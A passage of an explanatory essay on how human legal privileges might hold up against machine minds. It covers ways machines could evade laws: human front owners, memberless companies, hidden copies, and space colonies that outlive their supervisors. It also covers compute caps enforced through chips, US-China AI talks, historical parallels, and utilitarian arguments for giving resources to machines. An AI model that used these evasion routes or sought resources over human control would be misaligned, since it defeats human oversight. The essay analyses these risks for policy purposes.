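A government that noticed humans losing control could pass stricter laws, such as a ban on machine-run businesses. It would then have to enforce those laws against the machines and everyone who profited from them. Some of the businesses would move abroad, and others would hide or pay people to pose as their owners.

### Competition from abroad

Imagine two countries with economies of equal size. One keeps machine minds out of most jobs and grows at 3% a year, while the other lets them do everything and grows at 10%. After twenty years, the first economy is about 1.8 times its original size and the second about 6.7 times.

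People in the slower country might be content. They still govern themselves, and if the population hasn't grown, average income has risen by about 80%. They can refuse to let machines vote, buy local land or run local companies. It would be harder to keep out services delivered over the internet. A shopkeeper could pay a machine lawyer abroad a few cents for advice on her lease, and her government would have to block foreign websites to stop her.

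Savers would also want to invest abroad. If investments grew as fast as each economy, $10,000 would become about $18,000 at home in twenty years and about $67,000 in the faster-growing country. If the government allowed this, its citizens' savings could pay for the machines it had banned. If it didn't, voters could work out what the ban was costing them, and some party would probably offer to repeal it.

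Military threats would be the hardest pressure to resist. If the faster country spent 2% of its GDP on its armed forces, the slower one would have to spend about 7.4% of its own to match it after twenty years, 28% after forty, and more than its entire GDP after sixty. Nuclear weapons might make this gap matter less, since a poor country can use them to deter a rich one. But if the faster country's machines invented a reliable defence against missiles, the slower country's survival would depend on the faster one choosing not to attack.

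If the bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States passed, developers could generally get around them by moving elsewhere. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this point about local bans in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He therefore thinks a ban on superintelligence needs an international agreement, though each country could enforce it on its own territory.

### Machines built in secret

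Even a worldwide ban might not stop people from building machine minds in secret. Hanson suggested in 1994 that people might use cryptography to hide illegal uploading. He also worried that a pirate who stole one copy of an upload could run millions more as slaves "in various hidden corners" and torture them without leaving physical evidence. A ban could therefore leave machine minds controlled by the people least likely to treat them well.

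How easily someone could hide machine minds depends on the hardware. By Hanson's figures for a tiny, fast upload, a million of them would draw about 16 megawatts, roughly what a large factory might use, so inspectors could easily miss them. Training a powerful AI system today takes an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips, which is much harder to hide. But once the system is trained, a thief can copy the software and send it across a border at almost no cost.

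Hanson also argued that delaying uploads would make their eventual arrival more sudden, because computers would keep improving during the ban. If running an upload cost $1 million today and the price halved every two years, an investor with $1 billion could start 1,000 uploads now, or about a million after a twenty-year ban. Wages that might have fallen over decades could collapse within a few years, leaving governments little time to arrange taxes and pensions. Hanson thought a sudden change would also risk war and social unrest.

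Hanson also expected a delay to increase inequality. With cheap hardware, the first few uploads could run very fast from the start and gain years of experience before others caught up. Employers would then have little reason to hire copies of anyone else. He concluded that people who wanted a fairer transition should, if anything, speed up the research.

This is a good argument against banning uploads while letting computers improve freely, but a weaker one against delay in general. In a footnote, Hanson said that delaying advanced nanotechnology would probably make its arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up. A government could similarly slow the improvement of computers, or use the delay to help people buy shares and other assets. Twenty more years of human rule would also be worth something to the people alive then.

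### People who lend their names

If only humans could own companies, a machine could look for a human to pose as the owner. A machine whose trading business earned $10 million a year might pay a retired teacher $50,000 a year to sign the business's documents. Anyone who checked the records would find a human owner with a real address.

The machine would be taking a risk, because without legal personhood it couldn't sue the teacher if she kept the $10 million. Legislators could encourage her to keep it by making all secret side agreements void and letting her keep whatever was in her name. But a machine could spread its wealth among a thousand such people. If 2% of them kept their share each year, the machine would lose about 2% of its wealth a year, which a fast-growing business could treat as a tax.

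It might eventually do without the teacher. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law already let someone create a company without any members. That person would set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement requiring it to do whatever a certain program decided, and then resign. The program would then control the company, which is a legal person, without being one itself.

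A model law that many American states follow dissolves such a company after 90 days without members. Bayern thought the operating agreement could override that rule. Alternatively, two companies could own each other, so that each would always have a member. Other lawyers have disputed his reading. A legislature could settle the matter by requiring every company to have a living human somewhere in its chain of ownership, in which case the machine would need the teacher again.

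Since 2016, Britain has required companies to name the people who control them, but a company run by a machine could name a person paid to pose as its owner. If investigators asked her to explain last month's largest purchase, she might say that she always follows her software's advice, and an honest owner might say the same. As machines became better at business, it would get harder to tell a paid front from a real owner with a good software adviser.

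### Companies that outlive their supervisors

Machines could also escape supervision by accident. In his interview with Platt, Moravec said he expected companies to build robot factories in space, where they could manufacture very efficiently and do hazardous research. A company would need to send only a small "seed colony" of robots, which would radio its results home in code. But if the company went out of business, nobody would be left to supervise its research division. Moravec said the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He expected these machines to turn all the local materials into more machines, and he didn't think humanity would last long under those conditions.

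A bankruptcy court could appoint a new supervisor, but she would struggle to keep up with a machine on Mars. A radio signal can take about 22 minutes to get there, so she might wait 44 minutes for an answer. A machine that thought 260 times faster than a person, like Hanson's tiny upload, could do about eight days' worth of human thinking in that time.

Engineers could instead design the machines' chips to shut down unless they received new permission from Earth every week. If a company failed, its permissions would expire. This could work well for a colony that bought its chips from Earth, but one that made its own could leave out this feature. Governments would therefore have to keep chip factories out of space or inspect them very closely.

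### Who counts as human?

To enforce any of these laws, officials would need to know who was human. In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they wanted. Most wanted robots to be weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill, and to stay lower in status than people. He then asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself. They said he should lose all his human privileges and be treated like any other robot.

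The students' rule is simple, but some people would have strong reasons to break it. Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains a company had frozen after death in the hope of reviving them. A dying person might also upload to survive, even if it meant losing her house and her vote, and her children would probably help her hide it. Moravec's plan, by contrast, paid people who gave up their human status.

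Gradual changes would be harder to police. If a man replaced 1% of his brain with electronics every year, he would still seem human after the first operation. After a hundred years, he would have no biological brain left, although no single operation would have turned him into a machine. A law could set a limit of, say, 10%, but officials would have to examine people's brains to enforce it.

Unmodified humans could lose their power under a looser law even if it kept out every machine. If 1% of people enhanced themselves until each was 100 times as productive as an ordinary worker, they would produce about half of everything. As legal humans, they could also vote, own land and run for office, so a small enhanced class might end up governing unmodified people.

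Philosophers disagree about whether enhanced people could have a higher moral status, meaning they would matter more for their own sake. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that they could not. He treated moral status as a threshold passed by anyone who can reason and respond to moral demands. On his view, extra intelligence doesn't raise a person's status further, just as a clever adult today doesn't matter more than an average one. Nicholas Agar later argued that a higher status was possible even if ordinary people couldn't understand what it consisted of, much as animals can't understand what makes humans special.

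*Weak transhumanism*, a paper on human enhancement, also cites Gray, who argued in 2020 that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status. Gray's view gives Hanson's students some support. If Buchanan is right, taking away a professor's rights because he has become an upload is much harder to justify, provided he can still reason and respond to moral demands. Enhanced people might demand privileges over everybody else if Agar is right.

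None of these views gives officials an easy test. *Weak transhumanism* describes an otherwise ordinary person who can run at 100 miles per hour. This enhancement is radical, but there seems to be no reason to think it changes her moral status, and it would not give her much power over society. A law meant to protect human primacy would have to measure mental abilities or the number of copies a person had made, and a rich person might be able to hide both.

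### Limiting computing power

Aguirre thinks governments can prevent superintelligence if they act before anyone builds it. He argues that once it exists, they would have as much control over it as a fern has over General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't understand the company's decisions, and somebody might soon rewrite the bylaws.

He proposes a hard cap on the computation used to train an AI system and another on how fast the finished system can run. Governments could enforce both through the companies that supply the chips. Only one firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and a few companies, including NVIDIA, AMD and Google, design the hardware.

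Much of the enforcement would rely on the chips. Each would hold a secret key for signing messages, and a monitoring station could estimate its location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replied within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay a chip's reply but could not make the chip appear closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light.

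Chips could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would stop an owner from secretly joining thousands of them into a cluster. They could run for a limited time and then stop until they received new permission. Several governments could share control of that permission, for example by requiring signatures from three out of five. Aguirre points out that phone companies already use similar technology to lock stolen phones remotely.

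These controls would make some of the escapes much harder. A machine that hired a retired teacher as its owner would still need permission for its chips, and a laboratory that smuggled chips abroad would have to explain why the chips were no longer responding from the expected location. Most people wouldn't notice the controls at first, because they would apply only to large clusters.

The plan's main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most powerful AI systems improved at that rate, developers could match one of them five years later with about 1% of the computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered small clusters and perhaps single processors in home computers. Aguirre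 concedes that at that rate a computation limit wouldn't be useful for very long, and expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

The supply of chips could also become less concentrated. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers could rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy. He thought it was trying to build its own supply and was probably many years behind. Export controls are good evidence that governments can withhold chips from a large country, but they also encourage that country to make its own. Once it did, a cap on computing power would need its active help.

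### Have such bans worked before?

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is an encouraging example. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, profitable chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, because they damaged the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

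Scientists could detect violations because CFCs build up in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. Companies also had affordable substitutes. Aguirre proposes a substitute for AGI called "Tool AI", systems that could be very capable but wouldn't combine high intelligence, broad generality and the freedom to act alone. They might help a doctor find a cure but couldn't replace everyone in the hospital, so they would be less satisfactory for an employer whose main aim was to stop paying staff.

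Aguirre also notes that armies haven't created cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, though they probably could. He admits that they chose not to and didn't have to be stopped. He says the record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they strongly want "isn't great". A cap on computing power would therefore depend heavily on whether the United States and China each wanted a cap.

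### What the United States and China agreed

In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington. Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account, which Stan (2026) describes in *‘Always under human control’*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

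The United States and China each published a list of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the term AI. The Chinese list includes no limit on the AI either country may build.

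Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said they should cooperate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

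The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement, and Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how it would work.

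Even under a written version, human involvement could become a formality, as in the imagined benefits office, if officers had only seconds to approve a machine's plan. Other countries would also find compliance very hard to check. Radar can detect a missile but can't show whether a person or a machine ordered the launch. Inspectors would have a much better chance of counting chips in a data centre.

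The incident channel is more modest but may be more useful, because officials who already talk regularly can negotiate limits later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. A similar nine-year wait could be too long for a cap on computing power. If the computation needed for a given AI system kept falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would fall by a factor of about 3,800 in nine years.

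## What happened to earlier groups whose privileges outlasted their power?

No government has yet had to defend human privileges against stronger machines. The closest evidence comes from groups that kept special legal rights after losing the power they had used to win them. If legal rights can't last without power behind them, these should have weakened once nobody needed or feared the people who held them. Some disappeared within a few years, but others have lasted for centuries.

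### Japan's samurai

Japan's samurai were a hereditary warrior class who lived on stipends passed from father to son. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* puts them at five or six percent of a population of about thirty million. The country was largely at peace from the 1630s, so most samurai became officials rather than soldiers, but they kept their stipends for another two centuries.

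In 1868 rebels overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, and set up a new government in the emperor's name. Five years later it introduced conscription, which let it fill an army with farmers' sons. The government also had a strong reason to save money. According to Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, samurai stipends took up more than half of a feudal domain's spending.

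The shogun's retainers had lost the civil war, and by January 1870 they had lost about 82% of their stipends. Those who followed him to his new domain received an average of 55 bushels of rice a year, which Nakamura thinks was hardly enough to keep a family. The feudal lords did much better. The government wanted them to give up their lands peacefully, so it let each lord keep a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income. Many had been spending less than that on their households.

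In December 1873 the government offered samurai with small stipends six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, if they gave up their stipends permanently. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory for everyone and paid only in bonds. The largest stipends became bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income at 5% interest, so the interest would pay 25% to 37.5% of the old stipend each year. The smallest became bonds worth up to 14 years' income at up to 7%, which would pay up to 98%. These percentages apply to stipends that the government and the lords had already cut, and inflation soon reduced what the interest could buy. Samurai in the south-west rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them.

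The men who ended the stipends were mostly samurai themselves. Belonging to the same class as the rulers didn't save the samurai's privilege, though it may have got them better terms. Some samurai had also stopped believing they should receive stipends. Abei Iwane, a former domain official, fought his prefecture's governor for the right to surrender his, because he thought anyone who received unearned income deprived somebody else of a day's labour. Only 10–20% of the samurai in his area were willing to give theirs up.

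Many retainers ended up as wage earners, while the lords generally became investors. Even without stipends, families that stayed in the elite could pass on their position. *Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (2025) finds that the sons of elite fathers, samurai or not, were about 30 times more likely to join the elite than men in general.

### Britain's landed peers

Most members of Britain's House of Lords had inherited their seats, and until 1911 the House could reject any bill. By then the peers had been losing power for decades. Parliament had given the vote to most men, and cheap American grain had cut the rents landowners could charge.

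In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The Liberal government stayed in office through two general elections, and King George V agreed to create hundreds of new Liberal peers if the Lords kept resisting. The Lords gave in and passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. They could now delay a tax bill for only a month and most other bills for about two years. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers.

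The peers received no compensation for losing their veto, but they kept their land and titles. Later governments taxed the land heavily. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949, and many families sold their estates. Other families are still very rich, including the Duke of Westminster's, which owns much of Mayfair in London.

George V would have had to find hundreds of suitable Liberals to carry out his threat. If machines could vote, the owner of a copyable mind could add voters by copying it.

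### Treaties with Native Americans

According to a University of Nebraska–Lincoln account, Britain and the United States first made treaties with Native American nations because neither could defeat them. After 1812, settlers increasingly outnumbered Native Americans. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used software to compare the language of around 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and ranked them by their demands on the tribes. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making and took a larger part in negotiations, but this made little difference to the terms.

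Spirling concludes that legal arrangements do little for a much weaker party. But his ranking measures what the agreements demanded, not whether the government honored them. The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache found that the government might not honor an agreement it had made.

Under the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, these three tribes accepted a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. The United States could take none of the shared land unless three-quarters of the adult men living there signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for a sale, and an official certified that there were only 562 adult men. A later payment roll listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had misled them about the terms. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900, as one section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation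 in Idaho.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued to stop it. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had the power to break treaties with tribes. The Court declined to consider whether the signatures were fraudulent and described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment". It said that if the tribes had been harmed, they would have to ask Congress to put it right. Many Native Americans couldn't vote in congressional elections, and Congress didn't make all of them citizens until 1924.

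The tribes were to receive $2 million for about 2.15 million acres, or 93 cents an acre. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*, Kiowa landholdings fell by over 90% between 1887 and 1934, and a federal commission awarded the three tribes another $2 million in 1955. The society also reports that the Indigenous population of the United States fell from an estimated eight million in 1492 to less than 250,000 around 1900. Estimates for 1492 vary enormously, and disease caused many of the deaths, but this is the only case here in which a group's survival was in doubt, as well as its wealth and power.

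Some treaty promises still have legal force. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that land promised to the Creek Nation in 1833, including most of Tulsa, was still a reservation for the purposes of federal criminal law. Congress had broken many promises to the Creek, but it had never clearly abolished the reservation. The ruling didn't return any land, and Congress could still reverse it. The case suggests that people who want a legal protection to last should ensure that only an explicit law can end it, because legislators may never pass one.

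Congress still has the power that Lone Wolf challenged. In *Veneno v. United States*, the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the theory that Congress has near-unlimited power over tribes. Gorsuch (2025) wrote in dissent that the theory "should make this Court blush", but only one other justice joined him.

### White rule in South Africa

When Britain united its South African colonies in 1910, it left almost all political power with the white minority. Later governments reserved most of the land and many skilled jobs for white people, and eventually took the vote from nearly everyone else. By the early 1990s white people made up about an eighth of the population.

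South Africa's white government had by far the strongest army in the region and had built six nuclear weapons. But the economy depended on black workers, who organised large strikes from 1973 onwards, and employers needed more of them in skilled jobs. Protests spread through the townships, other countries imposed sanctions, and in 1985 foreign banks refused to renew the country's loans. In a 1992 referendum, about 69% of white voters supported negotiating an end to minority rule. The country held its first election open to adults of all races in 1994.

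White negotiators in South Africa gave up control while they still had a lot to bargain with. In return they got seats in a power-sharing cabinet for up to five years, protection for civil servants' jobs and pensions, and a constitutional clause on property. Their main party left the cabinet after two years, but white property holdings have lasted much longer. A government audit in 2017 found that white people owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals. In 2025 the president signed a law that allows expropriation without compensation in some circumstances.

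This case supports Hanson's warning about excluding the workers an economy depends on. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to people whose work had lost its value, because the new government still needed white South Africans' skills, taxes and investment.

### Weak groups that kept their place

Pensioners are the most encouraging example. Most no longer work, and they would be unlikely to defeat the young by force. The United States has promised public pensions since 1935, but the legal promise is weak. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant, had paid into the system for 19 years when the government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party. In 1960 the Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future benefits, so Congress could take his away.

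American pensioners are therefore in much the same legal position as Lone Wolf's tribe, but Congress treats them far better. When it raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67 in 1983, it spared everyone over about 45 and phased in the change over decades. Pensioners vote in large numbers, their children would otherwise have to support many of them, and younger voters expect to grow old. Nestor had no vote and few supporters in Congress. Governments can still cut popular pensions, as Greece did repeatedly after its debt crisis began.

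Constitutional monarchs have kept their status by giving up power. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, but Charles III still has his palaces and a public grant that cost about £2 per person in 2025–26. Sweden's king lost his last political powers in the 1970s and kept his throne.

Very small states still govern themselves, which is harder than keeping privileges. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and abolished its army in 1868. A neighbour would gain little by conquering it and would alarm the rest of Europe. A small state with something valuable may need a stronger state to protect it. Iraq seized oil-rich Kuwait in two days in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out the following February.

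### What protected them?

| Case | Time held | Compensation | Who enforced the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai stipends | Over 250 years, but only 8 after the 1868 revolution | Bonds paying roughly 25–98% of an already reduced stipend | A government led mostly by samurai |
| British peers' veto | 79 years after the first big extension of the vote in 1832 | None, but they kept their land and titles | The peers themselves, until the king backed the government |
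| Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land | 33 years | About $2 million, and $2 million more in 1955 | Congress, which broke it |
| White rule in South Africa | 84 years | Property rights, pensions and a temporary share of power | The white-led army and police |
| American public pensions | Since 1935 | Still in force | Congress, under pressure from voters |
| British monarch's status | Over 300 years since the last veto | Still in force | Parliament |
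| Liechtenstein's independence | Over 150 years without an army | Still in force | Its neighbours' restraint |

None of the groups that kept their privileges did so by ruling people who had become much stronger than they were. Pensioners kept an income, monarchs kept a title and a palace, and Liechtenstein governs only itself. This history therefore gives much more reason to hope that humans can live well than that they can stay in charge.

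Low cost seems to have helped some groups keep their privileges. The British monarchy takes a tiny fraction of public spending, while the samurai took more than half of a domain's. If people needed only 1% of a machine economy's income, their cost would be closer to the monarchy's. But Congress took land from Lone Wolf's people even though it was only about 0.1% of the contiguous United States. Settlers wanted farms there, and the owners had neither votes nor a patron. Having only a small share of the world's wealth might protect people just as poorly if particular machines wanted that share.

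Bargaining early also seems to have helped. The feudal lords and white South Africans got good terms while they still had something to offer. By the time Lone Wolf went to court, his tribe had nothing Congress needed except its land.

These cases could easily mislead because they are famous and hand-picked. A writer who wanted to reassure people could choose the British and Swedish monarchies, which survive. But nearly every country in Europe had a monarch in 1914, and most of those monarchies no longer exist. The Russian tsar also lost his life. Similarly, Liechtenstein survived, but hundreds of small German states disappeared in the nineteenth century. A fairer test would follow every group that had legal privileges in, say, 1800. Spirling comes closest because he studied hundreds of treaties, but he covered only one country and one kind of promise.

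### How machines would differ

In every earlier case, the group that gained power was human, so its members could marry into the old elite, and often wanted to. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress whose dowry helped pay for his palace. Japanese families without a son could adopt a man to marry their eldest daughter. Within a generation or two, the old and new elites shared grandchildren. A designed machine would have no human grandchildren, though an emulation might remember having some and want to protect them.

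Power also shifted slowly in the earlier cases. The population of the United States took 110 years of births and immigration to grow nineteenfold, from about 4 million in 1790 to 76 million in 1900. Factories could increase the number of machine minds nineteenfold much faster, so people who planned to bargain while they still had leverage might have only a few years to do it.

Human successors also needed the same things as the people they displaced. However badly the settlers treated the Kiowa, they had to leave the air breathable and the soil fertile, but machines could operate without either.

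People can try to shape what machines want, an advantage no earlier group had over those who displaced it. The Kiowa had no such influence over the settlers, nor the samurai over the conscripts who replaced them. If engineers could build machines that wanted to keep promises to humans, the history of broken treaties would be a poor guide to the future.

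## Is it wrong to favour humans by law?

Few people today would defend the samurai's hereditary stipends or white rule in South Africa. Some philosophers think laws that favour humans over machine minds could be unjust too. Even if they are right, such laws could last, since unjust laws have often survived for centuries.

### The utilitarian case

Utilitarians judge a law by how much well-being it produces. Total utilitarians add up everyone's well-being and subtract the suffering, so a world can improve because people become happier or because there are more happy people. Their case against favouring humans has four premises:

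1. A given amount of well-being counts equally, whoever has it.
2. Some machine minds could have well-being.
3. They could get more of it than humans do from the same resources.
4. A law that reserves resources for humans keeps those resources from machine minds.

If all four are true, the law makes the world worse than it could be, because the reserved land, energy and money would do more good elsewhere.

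In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar thought to attack utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters" who gained far more from any sacrifice than their victims lost, so utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to them. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but easy to imagine a population millions of times larger.

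Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could eventually build something like Nozick's monsters. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary", for a being that gains far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. They list nine traits that could produce one:

- Machine minds could reproduce as fast as factories made computers.
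- They could live more cheaply, since they need no housing, food or medicine.
- They could think thousands of times faster and so fit many more years of experience into one calendar year.
- They could spend more of their time happy, because engineers could leave out the boredom and pain that evolution gave people.
- Their pleasures could be more intense than anything a human brain can feel.
- They could have wishes that are very easy to satisfy.
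- They could have stronger wishes than any human.
- They could have more of other things that philosophers think make a life go well, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement.
- They could be whatever size turns resources into well-being most efficiently, and it would be a coincidence if that were the size of a human mind.

Some of these traits matter only on some theories of well-being. Intense pleasure matters if well-being is pleasure, for example, and easily satisfied wishes matter if well-being is getting what one wants. A low cost of living matters on almost any theory. Shulman and Bostrom also distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", beings with a higher moral status than humans, whose interests would count for more than equally strong human interests.

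In an illustration that Shulman and Bostrom use, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten machine minds for a year, which gives the machines 120 months of life for each human month. If a law reserved enough energy to support 1,000 people for a year, the same energy could have supported 120,000 machine minds for that year. Assuming a year of life is equally good for a human and a machine, the law would cause a net loss of 119,000 good years. If a machine's year were ten times as good as a human's, the net loss would be equivalent to 1,199,000 human years.

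### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be at least 90% as desirable for ordinary humans as keeping everything, because machine minds would make civilisation so much richer.

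The utilitarian figure follows from arithmetic if well-being rises in proportion to resources, but the human figure is a judgement that depends on how much people want. If the economy grew a millionfold, humans with 0.01% of it would have 100 times as much as humanity has today. That is two tenfold increases, compared with six if they had everything, so people who valued each tenfold increase equally would get a third of the possible gain. The economy would have to grow by a factor of 10^40 for them to get 90% of it. People who wanted little more once they were 100 times richer would reach 90% with much less growth. People who wanted to rule might not be satisfied with any amount of wealth, since machines would control nearly everything.

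In the essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks describes this deal as giving AIs the cosmos and humans a terrarium. He thinks it still shows utilitarians' priorities, because they would almost certainly choose AIs over humans if they had to pick one.

Strict utilitarians would also have trouble keeping the deal. Once super-beneficiaries existed, they would get more out of the last 0.01% than humans would. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism would then require people to hand over everything and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful. They defend the compromise because people may be wrong about ethics and disagree about it, and because a fight could leave either side with nothing. They add that many people think it right to protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos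 and the British royal family.

To make the deal last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy machine minds that want to uphold it and would design their successors to want the same. This raises another moral problem, because many people would object if parents genetically engineered a child to support the existing order. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a machine some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. A machine might also hold the preference comfortably, while an engineered child might feel guilty or suppress part of her personality.

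In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argued that consent isn't always enough. If one unusually compliant mind agreed to bad conditions, copies of it could form an enormous exploited underclass. They recommend trying to avoid creating any mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

### Discrimination by substrate

In 2014 Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed a "principle of substrate non-discrimination". A mind's substrate is the material it runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. The principle holds that two minds have equal moral status if they work in the same way and feel the same things, whatever their substrates. A companion principle holds the same for beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so a mind made in a factory would matter as much as an identical one that was born.

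If an emulation of a Utah lawyer had all her abilities and feelings, it would matter as much as she does, and Utah would need a good reason to deny it legal personhood. The principle is much less help to most designed systems, which don't function like any human. People who think only living tissue can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny that it would ever apply to a computer.

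Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions. Mary Ann Warren thought relationships could raise a being's moral status, so a pet matters more than its abilities alone would justify. Shelly Kagan thinks a severely cognitively disabled person has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the person could easily have had typical human abilities. Neither exception clearly justifies putting humans above equally capable machines. Warren, for instance, thought certain mental capacities were enough for moral status, whatever a being's relationships.

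Equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to the younger of two patients because that patient would benefit more. Parents can put their own children first without thinking that other children matter less. Similarly, a law could treat machines differently because they can be copied, even if it would be wrong to treat them differently because they run on silicon.

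### Votes and incomes for copies

If copies of a machine mind could vote, whoever controlled enough of them could win any election. A company that wanted to abolish human pensions could run millions of copies of one loyal mind on polling day and delete them the next morning. Equal votes are fair partly because nobody can manufacture voters, and copying would make that possible.

A basic income has the same problem. If a town of 1,000 people shares $20 million a year, each person gets $20,000. If somebody then creates 999,000 machine minds with equal claims, everyone gets $20 a year, which is too little to keep a human alive but perhaps enough for a machine to live quite well. Giving each recipient an equal benefit instead of equal money would be no better for humans. The town's money would support far more life if it were spent on machines.

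Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could reproduce as quickly as machine minds could. If anyone could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit births. They might set quotas, or make prospective parents put up enough money to support the child. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, governments might make them share their votes with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that similar rules for machines could be acceptable.

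Sharing votes would be hard to keep fair. If a woman made 999 copies of herself, each of the 1,000 would have a thousandth of a vote. A copy who had lived separately for thirty years, paid taxes and changed her politics could reasonably object to that share. A mind that a company designed from scratch would get no vote at all, because the company has none to share.

A law would avoid both problems if it limited how many minds anyone could create and gave the permitted ones full votes. The limit could preserve a human majority, at least while that majority controlled it. It would also be easier to defend than a human-only ballot, because it would restrict everyone who could make copies and wouldn't treat any existing mind as a lesser citizen.

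### Can machines have well-being?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that machines have well-being, writing in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs are "internally hollow" and do not suffer. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is less certain. His *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) describes a method that combines many theories of consciousness to estimate the chance that an AI is conscious. The estimates range from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. Better tests may not settle the matter either. Naaman and Pasquale argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (2026) that somebody would still have to decide whether what a test measured amounted to consciousness.

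The utilitarian argument for supporting machines can hold even if they are unlikely to be conscious. In the energy example, machines got 120 times as much life as humans from the same energy. A utilitarian who multiplied the benefit by its probability would therefore prefer to support machines if the chance that they were conscious was more than 1 in 120, or about 0.8%.

But the calculation assumes that conscious machines would be as happy as people. If they were as likely to be unhappy as happy, and to the same degree, the expected benefit would be zero however many there were. A utilitarian who believes that machines are conscious therefore still needs evidence that their lives would be good.

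Some utilitarians think well-being means getting what one wants, which might not require consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. If fulfilling that desire counted as well-being, anyone could produce enormous amounts of it by filling a warehouse with such machines. That seems a good reason to doubt that fulfilling such desires is worth much.

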